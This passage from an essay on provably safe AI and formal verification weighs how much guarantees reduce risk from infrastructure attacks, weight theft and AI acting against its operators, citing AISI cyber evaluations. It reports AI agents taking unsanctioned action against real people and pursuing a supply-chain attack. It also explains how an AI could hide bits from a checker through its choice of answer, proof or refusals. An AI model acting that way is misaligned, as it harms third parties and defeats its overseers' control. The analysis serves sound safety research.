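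A limit on outgoing data works best for computers that only store or train a model. A service that sends 100 million answers a day, each about 2,000 characters long, sends 200 gigabytes of text daily, so a strict limit would shut it down. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that text would need 500 days to copy a terabyte. The limit therefore gives defenders more time to notice a theft but doesn't make theft impossible, and it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

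Whether an attacker needs to steal a model depends on the harm. People who want a powerful model for crime can often wait for an open one. AISI found that the leading open models in mid-2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Preventing theft may therefore delay criminal misuse by only a few months. A government that wants to overtake the leading developer can't do so by waiting for its rivals' old models, so preventing theft removes much more of that risk.

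### An AI acting against its operators

A verified sandbox, a closed environment in which an AI runs, can stop the AI from breaking out through a software flaw. But the AI might still misuse access that its operators have given it, or persuade people to help it. If it writes its operators' software, it could also plant a backdoor without leaving the sandbox.

AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with something the victims get from others, such as a software package. ARIA's definition of a purely software-based attack excludes tampering with suppliers, so the kind of verified software it is funding might not have helped the intended victims. A verified sandbox could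 have helped if the agents reached the outside world through a bug, but not if someone had given them access.

Operators could make the sandbox a necessary step by sending every output through a gatekeeper. That would bring c close to 1, but q would then depend on specifying which outputs were safe, which critics think is impossible for open-ended work.

The table below shows how the three threats might combine if they made up the whole risk. Its inputs are invented but roughly follow this reasoning.

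| Threat | Share of total risk | c | q | s | Cut in this threat | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on infrastructure | 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% | 3.6% |
| Theft of weights | 20% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 44% | 8.8% |
| AI acting against its operators | 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 10% | 4.8% |

The total reduction in risk is about 17%. Half of it comes from the smallest threat, because a guarantee there comes closest to protecting a necessary step. Someone who thinks the total risk is large could reasonably want to devote substantial resources to a 17% reduction, but would still need a plan for the remaining 83%.

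### How well ordinary defences hold against AI

AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, is evidence about q for good conventional security. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, had experts review its design, and did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

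AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12, so its true success rate under those conditions is very likely at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models tested hypotheses about the network's services and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

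Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody watching it. A good security team might notice an intruder within fifteen hours. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest patches. Other conditions made the attack harder, since the network had no old systems to exploit, no cloud services and no staff to deceive.

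The most revealing condition arose by mistake, when AISI misconfigured a router and the models could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models effectively began with a foothold. Experts had designed and reviewed this network to resist attack, and they still missed the error. ARIA excluded badly configured systems from its bounded domain, so even verified software on every machine might not have closed this opening.

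The result shows that an approved design and standard precautions can have a q close to zero against a capable AI, at least when nobody is responding. This strengthens the case for trying something better, but the result does not show what proofs would have added, because AISI did not compare the network with a verified version.

Some targets are still too hard for AI attackers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Verified software might also belong in that category, but these tests don't establish that.

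*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten tries. This suggests that AI attackers can sometimes complete the later steps of an infrastructure attack as well as the break-in, though the result may not carry over to a working plant.

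Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software offers a different kind of evidence about q. Anthropic (2026) publishes the CVE records (public entries for known flaws) from the search. About two-thirds describe memory errors, which proofs like those Claude wrote for existing libraries would rule out.

The remaining third includes some of the worst flaws. One let people bypass the login of the messaging platform Rocket.Chat and gain administrator permissions. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let attackers forge the certificates that computers use to prove their identity. A program with either flaw can run normally. On this evidence, q might be around two-thirds for proofs that cover only memory errors and higher for proofs of full correctness. The estimate is rough because the list contains only public flaws, does not weight them by potential harm, and may overrepresent memory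 errors, which are easy for automated tools to detect.

### Slow repairs and old systems

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had identified 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. In May, eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%.

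The share with patches doubled, but the number without them rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers released about 100 of these patches a month over the period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. This estimate may be too long, since some of the reports were very recent, others may have been false alarms, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. Even so, the volume is clearly a burden. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

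Large organisations can move faster. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic warns that many people may not install a fix after it is released.

These delays are a good argument for proving software correct before release, because nobody has to report, fix or install a patch for a flaw that the software never had. But they also suggest that verified software could spread slowly, since a water company that takes a year to install a free patch will probably not replace its control system any sooner.

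Slow replacement reduces q in proportion to the share of systems that remain old. Suppose operators replace 5% of their original equipment each year. After three years, 15% is new, and the 12% reduction from the first example shrinks to 1.8%. After ten years, half is new and the reduction is 6%. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so 5% a year is not unusually pessimistic. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is too soon for most of that equipment to be replaced. It blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to longstanding weaknesses.

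Even the 1.8% may be too high, because attackers choose their targets. If a utility has 100 remote access points that each lead to the control system, verifying 50 does little to stop an intruder who can look for the other 50. In the formula, the unverified access points keep s close to 1 until almost all of them are gone.

Defenders can avoid much of this delay by choosing what to replace first. A verified firewall can protect old equipment that nobody plans to replace, if all traffic passes through it. Claude's proofs for existing libraries have a similar advantage, because users need an update rather than a new program. A few verified devices at points an attack must pass through may therefore remove more risk than verified software on half the machines in the country. ARIA's choice to begin with security-critical components makes sense for this reason, but the benefit depends on operators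 installing them in the right places.

### Persuasion and insiders

Persuasion is a particularly worrying alternative route because AI can write messages cheaply. If each employee has a 1% chance of falling for a convincing request for a password, the chance that at least one employee in a company of 300 does is about 95%. An attacker blocked by verified software can keep writing to the staff, so s could stay high even if most employees are careful.

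Insiders are more dangerous still, because they may not need to deceive anybody. Suppose 200 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being bribed or threatened into doing it. The chance that at least one gives in is about 18% a year. If only 20 people have access, the chance falls to about 2%, and achieving this reduction doesn't require a proof.

Verified software can help enforce limits on what a company's own staff can do. It could, for example, require two people to approve every copy of the weights, so that bribing one would not be enough to steal them. The specification is easy to write because it covers permissions and approvals, not employees' intentions. The rule would still fail if the two employees worked together or if an AI convinced both that the copy was legitimate. Proofs are therefore more useful against insiders than the usual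 division between technical and human weaknesses suggests, but only if the company is willing to restrict its staff.

### The cost of false confidence

A guarantee can also increase risk by encouraging people to take more of it. A utility that buys a verified firewall might get rid of its night-time security team, or connect equipment to the internet that it had previously kept offline. If the guarantee removes a share x of the risk and people respond by increasing the remaining risk by a fraction g, the benefit disappears when

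g = x / (1 − x)

People would cancel out the 12% reduction by taking about 14% more risk. They would have to take 400% more to cancel out an 80% reduction. False confidence is therefore a much greater danger when a guarantee protects one route among many, which is also when the word "guarantee" is most likely to mislead a buyer about the total risk.

Shared specifications also create a risk that many systems will fail together. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann expected trust to concentrate in specifications and their assumptions as AI produced more of the proofs. Suppose 1,000 water companies use independently designed firewalls, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. About ten companies will be vulnerable. If all 1,000 use the same verified firewall, and its specification has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all of them are.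 The average number of vulnerable companies is ten in both cases, but an attacker who found the shared mistake could cause a national disaster instead of a few local ones.

A good proof should make a serious flaw less likely than 1%, so sharing one specification may still be the better choice. Experts can also examine one specification far more thoroughly than a thousand. But anyone concerned mainly with catastrophes should care about the small chance that all the systems fail together, and keep an independent defence, such as a security team or a runtime monitor built by somebody else.

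The risk of false confidence is a reason to publish a proof's assumptions prominently and to keep monitoring the system. Companies can also be overconfident about a conventional firewall, so this risk isn't a good reason to leave software unverified.

### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on s. For attacks on infrastructure, a pessimist might choose c = 0.3, q = 0.5 and s = 0.8, which gives a reduction of 3%. An optimist might choose c = 0.4, q = 0.95 and s = 0.3, which gives 27%. Switching from the pessimist's value to the optimist's multiplies the reduction by about 1.3 for c, 1.9 for q and 3.5 for s. Yet most tests of verified software, including DARPA's, have concentrated on q.

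AISI could measure all three together by building two versions of a simulated company that differ only in whether the key software is verified. Both would need what Zero Energy lacked, including old equipment, cloud services and simulated employees who can make mistakes. The attackers would have the same budget in each version and could switch routes at any time. The relative difference in their success rates would directly estimate c · q · (1 − s) for that company.

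Twelve runs would be too few. AISI would need about 750 runs of each version to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 53% one, a relative reduction of roughly 12%. At $168 per run, the AI would cost around $250,000, far less than the £22 million ARIA has committed to building verified software. Making the simulated company realistic would probably cost more than the AI.

Thesis9 reports that AISI's next version of Zero Energy will test attackers who start outside the network separately from those who already have a foothold, which should help show how much narrow guarantees reduce risk. Verified remote-access software should hinder mainly the outsiders, while verified isolation between computers should hinder both groups. If neither made any difference, advocates would have to explain which attacks their proofs were supposed to stop.

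Simulations can't show which routes real attackers prefer. For serious incidents, the NCSC and similar agencies could publish how the attackers got in, what they did at each later step, and whether a proof could have stopped them. The data should cover harm as well as the number of incidents, because one attack on a power grid may do more harm than thousands of small frauds. Surveys of installed equipment could show how quickly operators adopt verified software and whether they reduce monitoring afterwards.

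None of this would settle how much each threat contributes to the total risk. Someone who thinks AI will do most of its damage through persuasion could accept every measurement of a verified network and still expect narrow guarantees to achieve very little, while someone mainly worried about stolen weights could see the same figures and want to fund the guarantees immediately.

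## Whether guaranteed tools can replace general agents

Verified networks, locks and chips leave an AI free to do anything their guarantees don't cover. A more ambitious plan would let powerful AI affect the world only through tasks whose results it can prove safe. This would extend narrow guarantees to systems with "a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence", which Dalrymple and colleagues particularly had in mind in 2024.

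In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued for running verified software extracted from powerful neural networks instead of the networks themselves, as he and Omohundro had proposed in their 2023 paper. He thought this kind of controllable "tool AI" could achieve much of what people hope for from superintelligence, including a cure for cancer.

### Releasing only proved answers

Suppose two power stations must supply 90 megawatts between them. Station A costs x² pounds an hour to produce x megawatts, station B costs 2y² pounds to produce y megawatts, and neither may exceed 70 megawatts. An operator writes these facts down as a task specification and asks for the cheapest safe split. The AI proposes 60 megawatts from A and 30 from B, which costs £5,400 an hour. It also supplies a proof. If A produced t megawatts more and B produced t less, the cost would be

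(60 + t)² + 2(30 − t)² = 5,400 + 3t²

3t² is positive unless t is zero, so every other split costs more. A checker confirms that the algebra is correct and that the split meets the 70-megawatt limits, then releases the answer.

This proof also meets Ammann's stronger condition, that the solution must be provably the only correct one, so the AI can send at most one bit in a hidden message.

The condition can easily fail. If the operator accepts any split that costs within 1% of the minimum, t can lie between about −4.2 and 4.2 megawatts. If the AI must answer in whole megawatts, it has nine possible answers, or ten counting a refusal, and can convey 3.3 bits. If it may answer to the nearest watt, it has about 8.5 million possible answers and can convey 23 bits, enough to spell a four-letter word. The operator can remove most of this capacity by rounding the AI's answer.

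The operator must also throw the proof away after checking it, because the AI could have proved the same fact in many ways and hidden a message in its choice of proof. Refusals can also reveal information, and the total grows over many uses. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that a limit on each use of the AI implies a limit on the number of uses. An AI that declined ten questions in a thousand could convey about 78 bits by choosing which ten.

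Uniqueness is much harder to prove for realistic problems. Grid operators also decide which stations to switch on, and 50 stations have about 10¹⁵ on-off combinations, of which the proof must rule out all but one. Two identical stations create a tie, though the operator can break it with a rule such as using the lower-numbered station first. Uniqueness suits software even less, because countless programs satisfy any given specification, including ones that differ only in variable names. Strict uniqueness would exclude most of the verified code Tegmark wants, unless engineers relaxed it to a cap on hidden information, as Ammann suggested.

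Suppose a shop wants an AI to answer a customer whose parcel is late. The shop can specify that any refund must be below £50 and that the order must belong to this customer. It can't write a formal definition of a reply that is honest, kind and free of manipulation. There is also no single correct reply. If the reply has 40 places where two wordings are equally good, the AI can choose among about a trillion versions and convey 40 bits of information through its choice. The shop could require a fixed template, but then it wouldn't need a powerful AI.

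### How much valuable work qualifies

A commenter asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work has formally verifiable answers but did not get a figure in that thread, and nobody appears to have published one since. The best data on how people use AI agents come from Anthropic and cover only its own model, Claude.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take, such as running code or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that counting single actions gives extra weight to programming jobs that involve many small edits. The large share of software work looks encouraging for guaranteed tools because formal verification works best on software, but much of software engineering, such as a request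 to make a page less confusing, has no formal specification.

The answer depends heavily on how much of the software work qualifies. If 20% of the software actions and 5% of the others belonged to tasks with a complete specification, 12.5% of all actions would qualify. With 60% and 20%, the total would be 40%. These percentages are invented, and the published data aren't enough to tell which pair is closer to the truth. The January edition of the Economic Index by Anthropic (2026) measured a task's complexity, the skills it involved, its success, Claude's autonomy and the user's purpose, but not whether anyone could have specified a correct result beforehand.

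Use is also spreading across more tasks, so a fixed set of specifications covers less of it. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Perfect specifications for all ten would have covered less than a fifth of the traffic.

Some of the agent tasks Anthropic described show what a proof might contribute. Claude estimated the risk scores, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were real or simulated. The last two columns are a rough judgement of what engineers could specify.

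| Agent's task | Average risk, from 1 to 10 | What a proof could cover | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move reactive chemicals around a laboratory | 4.8 | The robot keeps listed chemicals apart | Whether the containers have the right labels |
| Show medical records to people who ask for them | 4.4 | Only people with permission see a record | Who ought to have permission |
| Install fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | The new code does not crash | Whether it does what users need |
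| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | Spending stays below a limit | Whether the trades are sensible |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | Messages go only to invited people | Whether the message is accurate |

In each case a proof could limit what the agent was allowed to do without showing that it had done the job well. That would be useful, but it would still involve a general agent, which Tegmark wanted to avoid. Companies already set limits of this kind without proofs. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

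A government could demand proofs only for irreversible actions, but even that requirement could still be hard to meet. Anthropic classed just 0.8% of the tool calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample, but its example was sending an email to a customer, which is the kind of task that nobody can fully specify.

Researchers could answer the commenter's question with a survey. They would draw 1,000 tasks at random, have two teams independently write a specification for each, and count the tasks for which the customer accepted a specification as complete. The result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. They would also need to weight the tasks by value, because more valuable tasks are probably harder to specify, in which case a simple count would overstate the share of value that specifications could cover. One way to estimate a task's value is to compare it with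 advertisements for freelance work. Anthropic did this for a sample of about 400,000 coding sessions and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

### What machine learning does best

Hatfield-Dodds objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He was happy to use verified software wherever it does better, but he expected learned systems to keep doing the rest of the work, so people would still have to deal with the risks there.

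Tegmark's answer rests on his conjecture that more intelligent beings can turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into computer code. He observed that cats can't write down anything they know, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into code. By his reasoning, an AI close to superintelligence would be very good at turning its knowledge into provably safe programs. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark said, we would ask him to write the algorithm down and then verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

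The rocket is a favourable case because engineers have equations for its motion and can state where it should arrive. Suppose an AI exported its knowledge of how to recognise pedestrians into a million lines of readable code. Engineers could prove that the code never crashes, or that it gives the same answers as the original network, mistakes included. But to prove that it recognises pedestrians, they would need a mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. People turned to machine learning for this task largely because they could not write that definition. So even if Tegmark's conjecture is right, a more intelligent AI could turn much of what it knows into code without giving us a definition of correct behaviour to verify the code against.

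The work of Tegmark's own group illustrates the same limit. He said it was verifying Signal, a messaging app. A proof could show that only the intended recipient can read a message, but not that sending it was wise.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is weaker against a system that releases answers instead of programs. In the power station example, the AI could use any kind of machine learning to find the split, because only the result is checked. Omohundro also allows the AI to produce a simple neural network, if it comes with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. Neither version depends on explicit software outperforming machine learning. Both still need a specification, and machine learning tends to have the clearest advantage on tasks that lack one.

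### From a tool to an agent

A tool answers questions, while an agent acts. Hatfield-Dodds thought the difference would not last, because anyone could ask a tool which action would be best and feed its answer to a robot. He called the missing piece a "trivial for-loop". In simplified code, it looks like this:

```
while True:
    situation = observe()
    action = tool.best_action(goal, situation)
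    robot.execute(action)
```

The program observes its environment, queries the tool for an action, carries it out, and repeats. Nobody has to retrain the tool or give it goals of its own, because the user supplies the goal.

This argument works well against an ordinary chatbot that its developer has merely labelled a tool, but less well against a tool that accepts only formal problems. To use such a tool in the loop, somebody would have to give it a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, and a specification of acceptable actions. They could do that for a robot arm in a cage, and each command would come with a proof. Nobody has such a model for a robot in a family home, so the tool would have no formal problem to solve.

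But the restriction lasts only as long as the AI's owner keeps the checker in place. Anyone who has the weights of the powerful general model behind the formal interface can query it directly and run the loop without proofs. Omohundro agreed that turning the tool into an agent this way is a danger, and said his work aims to prevent it. He thought prevention would be easier if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate. But he took small reasoning models, such as Microsoft's rStar-Math, as a sign that AI running on a phone may soon be able to do harm. He therefore wanted infrastructure that AI cannot subvert, whoever is running it. Safety would then depend on protecting almost everything an agent could reach, rather than on keeping the AI a tool, which is the same problem of coverage that narrow guarantees already faced.

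Customers have meanwhile chosen agents. Anthropic found in its September 2025 Economic Index report that 77% of business use through its API involved automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude sessions were increasingly long-running agent tasks, whereas most had been conversations a year earlier.

Users also hand over more control with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising it, but had moved from checking every action beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong. Requiring a proof before every action would bring back checking in advance, although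 a machine would do it.

### Whether companies could afford the restriction

In the comments under Omohundro and Goldhaber's essay *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro wrote that an AI that can't prove its program or control policy meets the safety requirements "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that demanding proofs for every potentially dangerous use was nearly certain to be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification.

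Ammann and the commenter may disagree less than they seem to, because a proof-only rule for DNA synthesis machines and power stations would not affect most of the economy. But the AI systems Ammann has in mind include some that can manipulate the people who talk to them. Any conversation with such a system could be dangerous, so the rule would have to cover nearly everything. The commenter's objection is therefore strongest at the level of capability where Ammann thinks guarantees are most needed.

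A company that uses only guaranteed tools could be at a large disadvantage to a rival that uses general agents. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, 30 of them on tasks with a checkable specification. Guaranteed tools can save the company at most those 30 hours, leaving 70 hours of human work. If the rival's unrestricted agents can do 90 hours of the work, its people need to do only 10. Dalrymple accepted this kind of disadvantage in 2024 because he was counting on an agreement to stop rivals from exploiting it.

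Advocates first reply that AI makes proofs easy to produce. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. This saves work, but even effortless proofs would not help with the other 70 hours, because those tasks have no specification to prove. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also help experts write specifications, for instance by producing surprising counterexamples to a draft. That could move some work from the 70 hours into the 30.

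Ammann also expects costs to fall because a world model and a safety specification can be reused with each new AI system. Companies have to repeat most safety tests when they replace one AI with another, but the limits of a power line stay the same. Suppose a model and specification cost £2 million, while testing costs £300,000 for each new AI. The guarantee becomes cheaper than testing with the seventh AI, or after about three years if a new one arrives every six months. This is a good argument for a water network, where the same pipes stay in use for decades, but a poor one for customer service, where products and policies change constantly and somebody would have to keep rewriting the model.

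A better reply, which neither side made in these exchanges, is that people are running out of time to check what agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

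Proofs can reduce the time people spend reviewing agents' work. *Asking the Right Question*, by the Stanford researcher Miranda (2026), gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof but a very short statement. If a machine checks the proof, a person only has to check that the formal statement, or specification, means what it should. Suppose an employee has 20 hours of agent output to read each week, 40% of it could come with a proof, and reading a specification takes a tenth as long as reading the work itself. The employee's reading time would fall to 12.8 hours. A company in that position might adopt guaranteed tools to save money, even if no rule required it. Miranda warned, though, that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, so staff would have to read the specifications carefully.

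He is also more optimistic than most about how far this could go, and sees no reason in principle why even love could not be formalised. That does little to answer the commenter, because a company needs more than a language rich enough to express a specification. It needs a specification that someone has written and that its customers accept.

Regulation could give companies a reason to choose guaranteed tools where savings do not. Suppose an unrestricted agent earns a company £100 and causes an average of £80 of harm to other people, while a guaranteed tool earns £60 and causes none. If the company pays for a tenth of the harm, it keeps £92 by using the agent, so it will choose the agent. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it keeps only £20 by using the agent, so it will choose the tool. Ammann's proposal that developers must demonstrate safety above some threshold would have a similar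 effect, because the company could no longer use the agent.

Such a rule would work best for products used where the rule applies, such as aircraft and medical devices, and less well against a foreign competitor that can do research with unrestricted agents and export the results. International agreement would solve that problem, but ARIA had concluded by 2026 that timely agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely. A country acting alone could still require proofs for a short list of dangerous machines at a tolerable cost. If it required proofs for all uses of advanced AI, it would probably face the disadvantage the commenter described.

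Companies may also be able to increase the share of their work that guaranteed tools can do by reorganising it around checkable tasks. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. If a hospital replaced free-text prescriptions with a form listing the drug, dose and patient's weight, it could prove that no prescription exceeds a stated limit. The hospital would have to pay for the change and persuade doctors to use the form, and it would still need another safeguard for an AI that talks to patients.
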